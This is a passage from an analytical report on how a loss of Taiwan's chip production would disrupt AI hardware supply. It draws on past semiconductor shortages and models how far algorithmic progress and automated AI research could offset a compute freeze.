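| Neon, 2022 | 45–54% | Open-ended | Tenfold in China | Other suppliers, recycling | Supply tight into 2023 | — |
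| Memory, 2025–26 | None | — | — | Larger stocks | — | — |

### Stocks and second sources

In 1993, resin stocks lasted almost as long as the repair. Most chipmakers had one or two months' supply, and so did Sumitomo, according to Tech Monitor. Within about a month, Sumitomo had arranged to buy resin equal to more than half of its usual output from other Japanese producers. They could supply it because they had been running well below capacity, Tech Monitor reported. Some chip factories still ran short. A chip-testing company said its customers could not produce their normal volume, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trio-Tech's Earnings Dip Tied to Epoxy Shortage*.

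Dow Chemical could have been another source, since it had closed its own resin plant only two years earlier. Restarting the plant would have cost $3 million to $5 million. But Dow worried that Sumitomo would return to full production and put it out of business again, so it wanted Sumitomo to commit to buying five years of output. Sumitomo was reluctant. If Taiwan's fabs were lost but might reopen, companies deciding whether to build new fabs would probably want similar purchase commitments or a government guarantee.

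Stocks of chips also helped after the 2011 earthquake. Renesas expected finished chips and chips in assembly to cover about 70% of the orders due from its Naka factory by the end of May, according to a company statement carried by Evertiq. It also moved some production to its other factories and to outside foundries. Those sites supplied 10% of Naka's former capacity in June, and Renesas expected them to supply half by October.

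Renesas afterwards urged its customers to hold 3.5 to 4.5 months of chips. Holding four months of stock would be expensive for AI companies. At their 2025 rate of spending, the four big American chip designers would have tied up about $17 billion in components, and the chips would have lost value in storage.

A second supplier is no protection if both suppliers depend on the same factory. Toyota bought electronic control systems from several companies, partly to reduce the risk of a supply disruption. After the earthquake, it discovered that all of them bought the same microcontrollers from Naka. Honda had the same problem. Toyota took a week just to list 500 parts that would be hard to get. An AI company that splits its orders between Nvidia, AMD and Google is in much the same position, because TSMC makes the chips for all three.

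During the 2020 to 2022 shortage, chip buyers had little inventory and fabs had little spare capacity. The median buyer's inventory fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*. Median demand was as much as 17% above its 2019 level, and most fabs were already running at over 90% of capacity. Carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected, the department reported. In January 2022, companies still did not expect the shortage to end within six months, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices* (Shepardson, 2022).

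Because chip factories were already full in 2020–22, a fairly modest rise in demand caused a shortage that lasted more than a year. The resin industry, by contrast, got through the loss of 60% of its output in a few months. AI chips are closer to the 2020–22 case, because a loss of Taiwan would come on top of an existing shortage.

### Hoarding and double ordering

Memory chip prices rose in 1993 long before anyone ran out of resin. The average spot price, which buyers without long-term contracts pay, went from $39 to $89 per megabyte in four weeks as speculators bought up chips. Big computer makers with contracts expected to pay only about $30 more per machine, while small ones expected to pay $100 to $150 more. Tech Monitor called the shortage artificial because chipmakers had resin in their warehouses and other resin producers had spare capacity.

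Shortages also encourage double ordering, in which customers order more than they need. If a foundry delivers only half of what each customer orders, a customer that needs 100 wafers has a reason to order 200. It can also order 100 from each of two foundries and cancel the slower order. Either way, total orders are twice the real demand. In 1987, some memory buyers ordered more than they needed from several suppliers at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Eases Production Curb on Computer Chips*. In 1984, similar buying and overoptimistic forecasts of computer sales had led manufacturers to build too much capacity. Excess inventories and price wars followed.

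The memory shortage that began in 2025 led companies to stockpile again. By that November, the computer maker Lenovo had reportedly raised its memory reserves to about 50% above normal, and its competitor ASUS was also building up reserves, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Memory Chip Shortage Amid 'AI Boom' Raises Concerns Over Price Hikes*. Stockpiling can be sensible for each company but worsen the shortage for everyone else.

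After a loss of Taiwan, AI companies would probably place duplicate orders with Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign fabs. Those manufacturers would have trouble telling how much of the demand was real and, remembering earlier gluts, might build less. Hoarding finished accelerators would do less harm than hoarding resin or memory, because an owner can run an accelerator or rent it out. Hoarding spare parts is a bigger concern, because a data center owner who stockpiled network switches for future repairs could leave another owner's working GPUs idle.

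But hoarding would matter less than the physical loss. In 1993 prices jumped even though the computer industry still got most of its chips. If nine-tenths of supply disappeared, the shortage would be severe even if every buyer ordered only what it needed.

Price rises are also a poor measure of a particular accident's effect. Memory remained in short supply until the end of 1995, but an industry analyst quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law* attributes the length of that shortage to other causes. The Taiwan earthquake of September 21, 1999, stopped chip and motherboard production for nearly two weeks, and CIOL's *PC prices are rising* treats it as the trigger for higher computer prices. But four days before the earthquake, *Shortage of chips could add 10% to PC prices* (Arthur, 1999) reported that memory prices had already quadrupled since July.

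### Generic and specialized products

Automotive microcontrollers were much harder to replace than epoxy resin, a standard compound that a chipmaker could buy from another supplier. Toyota's suppliers had written software for Renesas's chips, and a different chip with the same functions might respond at a different speed, which matters when it controls an engine. Customers had also certified individual production lines, so Renesas could not freely change the equipment or the process.

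Even Renesas's own factories were not interchangeable, because they came from three merged companies, each with its own production methods. Renesas chose GlobalFoundries as an outside manufacturer partly because that company had taken over an old Hitachi fab, and some Renesas engineers knew it could make the chips.

An earlier accident at another Toyota supplier shows how much this matters. In 1997 a fire stopped an Aisin Seiki plant that made 80 to 90% of Toyota's supply of several brake parts. Other suppliers quickly took over production, and Toyota was operating almost normally within six days. After the 2011 earthquake, Toyota needed at least three months to recover, although the Naka plant made only 20% of the world's automotive microcontrollers.

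AI accelerators are more like the microcontrollers, because engineers design them for one foundry's process. One remedy, which Matsuo attributes to the management scholar Takahiro Fujimoto, is to make designs portable instead of keeping large stocks or duplicate equipment. For an AI chip, this would mean adapting the design to a second foundry's process and testing it there before Taiwan's factories were lost. That would save redesign time later, but the second foundry would still need capacity to make the chip.

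But AI developers have an advantage over carmakers. A car cannot leave the factory without its engine controller, so one missing chip can hold up thousands of dollars' worth of other parts. A developer with half the accelerators it wanted can still train a smaller model or take longer to train a large one.

Neon falls between resin and microcontrollers in how easily buyers can switch suppliers, because the gas is the same everywhere but few plants can purify it to the standard chipmakers need. Neon prices in China rose tenfold in March 2022, according to SPIE, the society for optics and photonics, and Intel expected supply to stay tight well into 2023. Chipmakers could still afford the gas. DeCarlo and Goodman, of the US International Trade Commission, put the American market for such laser gases at about $40 million, which is tiny compared with the value of the chips.

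Chipmakers had also been warned in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. Some then found other neon suppliers, and Ukraine lost about 20% of the world market. But in 2022 the United States reportedly still got nearly all of its chip-grade neon from Ukraine. Jones explains in R&D World that recycling systems existed but were costly, and that Ukraine's low costs made it the leading supplier again once the first scare passed. The same could happen with AI chips if backup factories cost more than Taiwanese ones and nobody pays the difference.

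### When output and prices recovered

Chip shipments can take months to return to normal after a factory restarts. After the 2011 earthquake, Renesas' Naka factory resumed mass production in early June, but Renesas (2011) expected shipments to reach their old level only at the end of September, even with help from other factories. The 2021 fire at Naka stopped production for 29 days, and output took 97 days to return to normal. In its *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire* (2021), Renesas expected shipments to recover in about the third week of July, four months after the fire. In both cases, the expected delay between the restart and normal shipments was longer than the stoppage.

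Very short interruptions can also cause large losses. *Slowing Moore's Law* describes a 2010 power failure of about 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba flash-memory fab. The fab was fully operating again after two days, but it lost 20% of its output for the quarter. Two days is only about 2% of a quarter, so most of the loss probably came from wafers that were being processed when the power failed. This supports the concern that even a short halt in Taiwan would spoil months of half-finished work.

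After the 2011 floods in Thailand, hard drive prices took longer to recover than output. Shipments fell 29% in the last quarter of 2011 and the average price rose from $51 to $66, according to IHS research figures in Evertiq's *HDD prices not to return to pre-flood levels until 2014* (2012). Manufacturing capacity was at or near its old level by May 2012, and volumes recovered by September. But the storage company Backblaze was not paying its pre-flood cost per gigabyte again until September 2013.

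Backblaze's own accounts show how much a buyer can soften such a shock. The price of the drive it normally bought rose 88% in two months. It switched brands, took drives out of external cases and asked friends and customers to buy drives for it. Over two years it spent $2.31 million. It estimates that it would have spent $2.92 million if it had kept buying the same drives and $1.78 million if prices had kept falling as before. By those estimates, these workarounds avoided slightly over half of the extra cost.

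Hard-drive prices normally fall every year, so returning to the old price after two years left them two years behind the trend. *Slowing Moore's Law* also estimates a two-year setback, by comparing retail prices with a rule that the cost of storage halves every year. It then predicted how prices would fall if the old rate resumed without any catch-up, but they fell more slowly. Under that prediction, a dollar would have bought about 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought 33.

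The flood probably explains the first two years better than what came later. The largest drive makers were absorbing competitors they had bought, and customers were moving from computers to tablets. Backblaze's costs were also falling more slowly years after the factories recovered, which suggests the technology was improving more slowly.

Car production partly caught up. Toyota's Japanese output was below the previous year's from March to July 2011 and above it from August to December. Adding up Matsuo's monthly percentages suggests that Toyota lost about 2.2 months of normal production and regained about 0.7 months of it by the end of the year. Its car plants were mostly undamaged and could run above their normal rate once parts arrived. Fabs that normally run near full capacity have much less room to catch up this way.

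### How far the comparison applies to Taiwan

The share of output lost matters more than proportionally, because the remaining producers have to fill the whole gap:

required growth of remaining producers = 1 ÷ (1 − share lost)

To replace Naka's 20% share, other producers would have needed to raise their output to 1.25 times its former level. The same figure was 1.33 times for the loss of a quarter of hard-drive capacity and 2.5 times for the resin explosion. It would be ten times for the loss of TSMC's roughly 90% share of advanced packaging. None of the earlier industries had to expand nearly that much, and most were also waiting for the original factory to reopen.

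Repairing Taiwan's fabs would also be harder. In 2011, as many as 2,500 outside workers a day helped repair Naka around the clock, cutting the expected time to restart from six months to three. About 1,600 a day came after the fire, according to Renesas (2021). Sending 2,500 to each of TSMC's six largest fabs in Taiwan would take 15,000 people, and those fabs need more specialized equipment than Naka did. The same toolmakers would have to supply all six at once, perhaps during a war.

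The recovery times in the table are therefore most relevant to a six-month halt that leaves Taiwan's factories and workforce intact. Even then, they are closer to a minimum than a forecast, because an AI accelerator takes more than five months to make, compared with about two for Naka's microcontrollers, so the wait after a restart would probably be longer. The hard-drive case suggests that after a two-year loss, prices might not return to their trend as soon as output recovered, but hard drives are a different industry, and it was already changing.

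Past shortages are mainly useful for showing how a permanent loss would disrupt supply. Stockpiles would still last only weeks or months, suppliers that share a factory would stop delivering at the same time, and factories elsewhere that were already full could add little output. Ukrainian neon is the closest case, because buyers could not count on the original plants returning. But other countries already produced neon in large quantities and China was expanding its share, whereas leading-edge AI chips have no comparable second producer.

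## Whether better algorithms could make up for missing chips

AI developers cut off from Taiwan would mostly have to get more out of the chips they already owned, whereas buyers of neon and epoxy resin could turn to other plants. Algorithmic progress would continue, but probably more slowly, because it depends partly on experiments that need compute and because some methods help mainly in larger training runs. If compute stopped growing for two years, better algorithms would make up for perhaps four to nine of those 24 months.

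### How fast algorithms improve

The most widely used estimate of algorithmic progress is that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

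Other estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because analysts compare different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gets 1.6-fold by holding training data and model size fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at models that reached some level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. Its 60-fold figure therefore describes how quickly the compute needed to reach a level falls after some model has first reached it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about threefold from the falling price of running finished models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating this as confirmation of the threefold figure for training, since the costs of training and running a model can fall for different reasons.

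Missing data widen the range further. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) address the second problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their central estimate of algorithmic progress is sixfold a year. But that estimate depends on how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, which they could measure only for three generations of Meta's Llama models. The result ranges from almost no progress to 50-fold a year, depending on which generation they use.

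In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's own best guess is that algorithms become about ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. His estimate includes post-training, the stage after the main training run in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. He finds the number hard to believe because it would make the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design.

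Better training data may explain part of the difference. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. In their small training runs, the newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold and the newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together, they cut it by only 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han think their runs were too small to benefit from some of the newer designs, and that careful data filtering may matter less for large models.

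Progress from better data could continue to some extent without new chips, because a developer can filter text or write better practice problems without a larger training run. But the developer still has to train models on the new data to find out whether they improve, and generating artificial data also takes chips.

### How much of the progress depends on scale

Some methods save the same share of compute in every training run. Others save a larger share in larger runs, so that share would stop rising once developers' runs stopped growing.

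Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for both kinds by retraining small language models with and without particular innovations. Most innovations saved less than half of the compute at every scale tested. The large exception was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which began to replace an older design called the LSTM in 2017. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy performance target and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the amounts of compute developers used in 2017, its advantage was about 77-fold.

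Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, their measurements imply a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and the benefits of both grow with compute.

This makes it risky to extrapolate from past progress. Suppose a developer keeps training models of one modern design, giving each more compute than the last. The series appears to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. The yearly gain comes entirely from the added compute, so it would end as soon as compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on chip supply could substantially slow algorithmic progress as well.

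However, their evidence comes from tiny models. Epoch AI points out that they extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute, and that the dependence on scale could change over that range. They also stop at 2023, so they leave out reasoning models. Epoch AI reports that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. But total research compute was still growing that year, so it doesn't show how a freeze in compute would affect progress.

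Estimates of how much frontier progress came from compute also conflict. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and attributed 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to the amount of training compute. Shared algorithmic progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 over the period, or about 3.5-fold a year, while the compute used to train the best-scoring model in their data rose nearly 5,000-fold.

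That factor is too large to be typical. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the comparison starts with a Llama model that was weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released. Ho and colleagues reach a more favorable result for algorithms. The best models improve by 0.55 points a year on their scale, and they calculate that algorithmic progress would still supply about 0.3 of those points (with a range of 0.1 to 0.5) if training compute stayed fixed. Their calculation assumes that researchers would keep finding improvements at the usual rate.

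Whether better algorithms could make up for missing chips depends on experiments, which also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and to training that did not feed directly into a released model. Small experiments are often not enough to test an idea. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

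### A model of slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe both roles of compute with two equations. The first concerns training:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon at a 50% success rate, C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function relates effective compute to the time horizon.

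The second equation, which economists use for research in general, concerns how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises. E is experimental compute, and λ determines how much research speeds up when E grows. β determines how much harder algorithms become to improve as they get better. If β is 1 and E stays the same, A's percentage growth rate halves when A doubles.

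A can therefore keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if experimental compute also keeps growing. After enough time, the two rates settle into a fixed proportion:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and OpenAI's compute for research and training both grew at roughly constant rates. Under the two equations, this is possible only if each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute takes twice as long to double, the time horizon does too.

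Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained models of different sizes with nearly the same algorithms. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope should be the same for both families. R², which would be 1 if the data fit this prediction perfectly, was 0.906. It was 0.949 after an adjustment for models that had too little or too much training data for their size.

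The fit is good, but it is limited evidence. It rests on two model families and 30 data points, many of them time horizons inferred from other benchmarks, and the largest models fall somewhat below the line. It also tests only the first equation, because a straight line within a model family doesn't show whether experimental compute drives the discovery of better algorithms.

One forecast of the effect of slower growth uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those projections, a model with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 if growth doesn't slow. For an 80% chance, the delay is seven years, because more of the necessary progress has to happen after growth slows. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, as results from the largest models tested weakly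 suggest, even a model with a 50% chance of completing a one-week task arrives seven years late instead of two.

These dates depend on the time horizon doubling every seven months. Ho and colleagues note that it may have been doubling about every four months since 2024, so the milestones could come earlier with or without a slowdown. More importantly for the Taiwan scenario, compute keeps growing throughout this forecast.

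### What a sudden freeze would do

If compute stopped growing, the time horizon would still grow for a while, because researchers would keep all of their chips and have ideas they hadn't tried yet. The proportional rule implies that growth would stop immediately. It misses this period because it describes only the rate at which progress eventually settles. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the adjustment before that point because it takes only months when compute is growing quickly, but that reason doesn't apply in a freeze.

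The second equation can describe the adjustment directly. With E constant, its solution is:

A(t) = A₀ × (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

A₀ is the quality of algorithms when the freeze begins, t is the number of years since then, and g is the initial growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37, so g is the natural logarithm of 3.5, or 1.25. If β is 1, algorithms improve by the same amount every year instead of by the same factor. A is then 2.25 times its starting value after one year and 3.5 times after two, compared with 3.5 and 12.25 times on the old trend.

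The table gives the results for other values of β. The last column compares effective compute with a trend in which training compute would have grown 2.5-fold a year.

| β | A after one year | After two years | After five years | Months behind trend after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3.5 | 12.25 | 525 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 17 | 15 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 19 |

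In the first row, the optimistic case, algorithms improve as fast as before, but AI still falls ten months behind because training compute has stopped growing. This case is also the least plausible. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate for OpenAI in which λ ÷ β is about 0.95, and a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts it at 1. At that ratio, β can be close to 0 only if λ is too, which would mean that extra experiments hardly help research. Doubling experimental compute probably doesn't more than double the speed of research, so λ would be at most 1 and β not much above 1. A β between 0.5 and 1 therefore looks more likely than 2.

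The delay depends little on how fast algorithms were improving before the freeze. If they had been improving tenfold a year and β is 1, A would rise 5.6-fold in two years, but AI would still be about 18 months behind, because the trend it is measured against would also have been faster. The delay is longer if much of the measured progress came from larger training runs. If only 1.6-fold a year of the 3.5-fold would have continued at a fixed scale, A would rise 1.9-fold in two years and AI would be about 20 months behind.

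Some new chips would probably arrive during a long loss of Taiwan's factories. On the high path for replacement supply, the installed base nearly doubles in three years. With β and λ both at 1, algorithms would improve about sixfold over those years, compared with 4.8-fold if no chips arrived and 43-fold on the old trend.

Algorithmic progress also depends on researchers, whom the basic model leaves out. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues include them, giving labor about two-thirds of the weight in research and compute one-third. Halving the growth of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. They expect hiring to slow along with chip purchases anyway, because the same investment pays for both. That seems less likely after a loss of factories than after a loss of funding, since companies with money but no chips to buy could hire more people. If research staff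 kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the appendix's numbers imply that algorithms would eventually improve about 1.35-fold a year, instead of slowing toward a standstill.

But those additional researchers would have to share the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure how well labor can replace experimental compute was inconclusive. The same question applies to automated researchers, and Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that AI labor alone produces no acceleration.

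Developers could also shift research chips from experiments to final training runs. A company that used 10% of them for final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, could double its training compute by raising the share to 20%, which would cut its experiments by only a ninth. At the growth rates in the table, that is worth about four months of normal progress. The shift would work best in the first year, and each further doubling would cut experiments by a larger amount.

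### Chinese developers as a test

American export controls have restricted Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, so their work is the closest real example of AI research with scarce compute. DeepSeek, the best-known case, came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within a few months and with less training compute, according to Epoch AI. An optimist could take this as proof that good algorithms can replace chips.

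But a lag of several months is about what one would expect from a developer with less compute and equally good algorithms. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 17.5-fold a year. A developer with a fifth of the leader's training compute would be about seven months behind, and one with a tenth would be about ten months behind. The lag stays that short only while the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's. In a freeze, the shortfall against the old trend would grow every month.

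DeepSeek also does not look exceptionally efficient in the data Mertens and colleagues collected. They estimate that it got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft got 60 times as much. The method may favor companies that train small models, which would make the comparison with Microsoft somewhat unfair. Still, the estimates give little support to the idea that scarcity forced DeepSeek to find far better algorithms than everyone else. Estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that Chinese companies use about the same share of their research compute for experiments as OpenAI does. If experiments were easy to do without, companies short of chips would presumably have cut them first.

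Chinese developers have also been able to learn from competitors with more compute. They can read published research and see which approaches worked in released models, without running all the experiments that failed. They can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI thinks distillation may have helped DeepSeek catch up, though it doesn't explain all of China's progress.

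Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad make the comparison even harder, because outsiders can't be sure how much compute Chinese developers had. A company that trained its model on hardware missing from the official figures would seem to have better algorithms than it does.

Distillation would remain useful in a worldwide freeze, since a copy of an existing model that needs less compute frees chips for other work. It would not advance the frontier, because someone has to train a stronger model before anyone can distill it. The leading developers would have no competitor with more chips whose models they could distill.

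## Whether AI systems doing AI research would change the answer

The estimate that better algorithms would make up for four to nine months of a two-year freeze assumes that humans direct the research. AI systems could raise that figure by doing the research themselves, because a developer can run many copies of an AI researcher on chips it already owns. At the level of automation reached in 2026, this would probably shorten the setback by a few months at most. Nearly complete automation could remove most of the setback, but only if research can speed up greatly without more computing power for experiments.

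### A software intelligence explosion

Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organization Forethought call the strongest version of this idea a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software does more research, and progress accelerates without new hardware. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

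Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the condition for this using the same equation for algorithmic progress as the freeze model, with AI labor as the research effort instead of experimental compute. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to A, the quality of the software, and:

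growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning r = λ ÷ β is above 1. For this to happen, each software improvement must add more than enough research effort to make up for the next one being harder to find.

Historical data on three fields of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. At the average values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. If r were 0.7 and β were 1, each doubling would take 23% longer than the one before, and the ninth would take about two years.

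Two of the three 90% intervals for r extend below 1. The estimates are also probably too high for a chip halt, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because the data come from years when compute was growing quickly.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two conditions for an intelligence explosion. AI must become able to do a larger share of research tasks, and it must also do more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. Without the second, developers have to spread the same chips over more tasks, and without the first, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. The paper estimates a return of 3.45 on capability and 1.07 on efficiency, both above the required threshold of 1, and an explosion occurs in 49% of its simulations. But its model covers only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out limits on experiments and training, so 49%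 is probably too high for a world without new chips.

### Whether labor can replace compute

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI systems doing research would need chips for their experiments, as human researchers do. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, calls this one of the strongest objections and tries to answer it.

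The dispute is about the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing developer would use four times as much compute per researcher with an elasticity of 2, but only 1.4 times as much with an elasticity of 0.5. If the elasticity is below 1, research on a fixed number of chips has a maximum speed, however many researchers there are.

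The table shows how much faster research would go if labor grew and compute stayed the same. The figures come from a standard economic formula, with labor and compute given equal weight.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
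| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No limit |

The limits depend heavily on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.71, which is close to one estimate for American manufacturing, giving labor two-thirds of the weight raises the limit from 6 to 16, while giving compute two-thirds lowers it from 6 to about 3.

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in AI research. It used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how each company's compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The first specification gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labor could easily replace compute. The second gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which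 would mean that labor could hardly replace compute at all.

The two specifications give different results because they define the research input differently. The first uses raw compute. Its price fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies increased their compute per employee by an even larger factor, which suggests that they could substitute compute for labor. The second uses experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Those runs grew so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not easily substitute labor for these experiments.

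The data are too weak to settle which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, but the second estimate depends on how that number changed.

Davidson has several replies to the objection. Estimates from other industries come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, while AI could multiply research labor by thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Better algorithms let developers run more experiments on the same chips, at least if the experiments don't have to grow along with the largest models. Near-frontier experiments have also become scarcer over the past ten years without slowing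 algorithmic progress.

The point about the past ten years is good evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence about a freeze, because part of the progress measured then came from methods that work best in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have looked for such methods because they expected to have more chips. During a long shortage, they might instead look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

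Davidson thinks an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 is most likely. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 in less than a year. He calls the note rough and these numbers very tentative.

### Measures of automated research in 2026

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also estimates that AI completed 26% of its research and development by itself in August, under high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in 2026, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

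These figures measure how much work AI does, and they could rise a lot without AI progress speeding up as much, because coding may not be what limits research and AI may take over the easiest tasks first. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced humans can complete. Outsiders also can't check most of the figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

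Anthropic has estimated the effect on progress more directly. Its staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, made them about four times as productive. But the company estimated that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one reported, so it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this calculation, estimating that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It also expresses doubt that the fourfold figure is a credible measure of productivity.

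This is largely the same dispute about elasticity. If labor and compute have equal weights, needing 40 times the labor to double progress implies an elasticity of about 0.5, and needing five times the labor implies about 0.7. Both are below the range Davidson considers most likely, though the comparison treats making researchers faster as equivalent to adding more of them.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could already accelerate its own progress without any growth in human labor or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Their condition is:

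return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5 > 1

A 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds 6.5 index points. The paper sets the return to research, which corresponds to r, at 1. With these values, each additional point of capability must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Over that period, a fourfold uplift, which the paper describes as very likely too high, would be about 9% per point, and a twofold uplift would be about 4%.

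The gain per point has probably been rising, so the average may understate what the newest models add. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold. But the threshold is based on a return to research that was estimated while compute was growing. If a freeze reduced that return to 0.7, each point would have to add 22% to reach the threshold.

### The chips that automated researchers need

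AI systems need inference compute to do research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 to do a researcher's daily work. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more compute to run than today's.

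It also uses all of OpenAI's inference compute, leaving none for customers. One percent of that compute would still support about 200,000 AI researchers, compared with the few thousand people a leading developer employs. Labor could therefore become plentiful without using much compute, and experiments would be the scarcer input. If a developer had 500,000 H100e for experiments, going from 2,000 researchers to 200,000 would cut each researcher's share from 250 H100e to 2.5.

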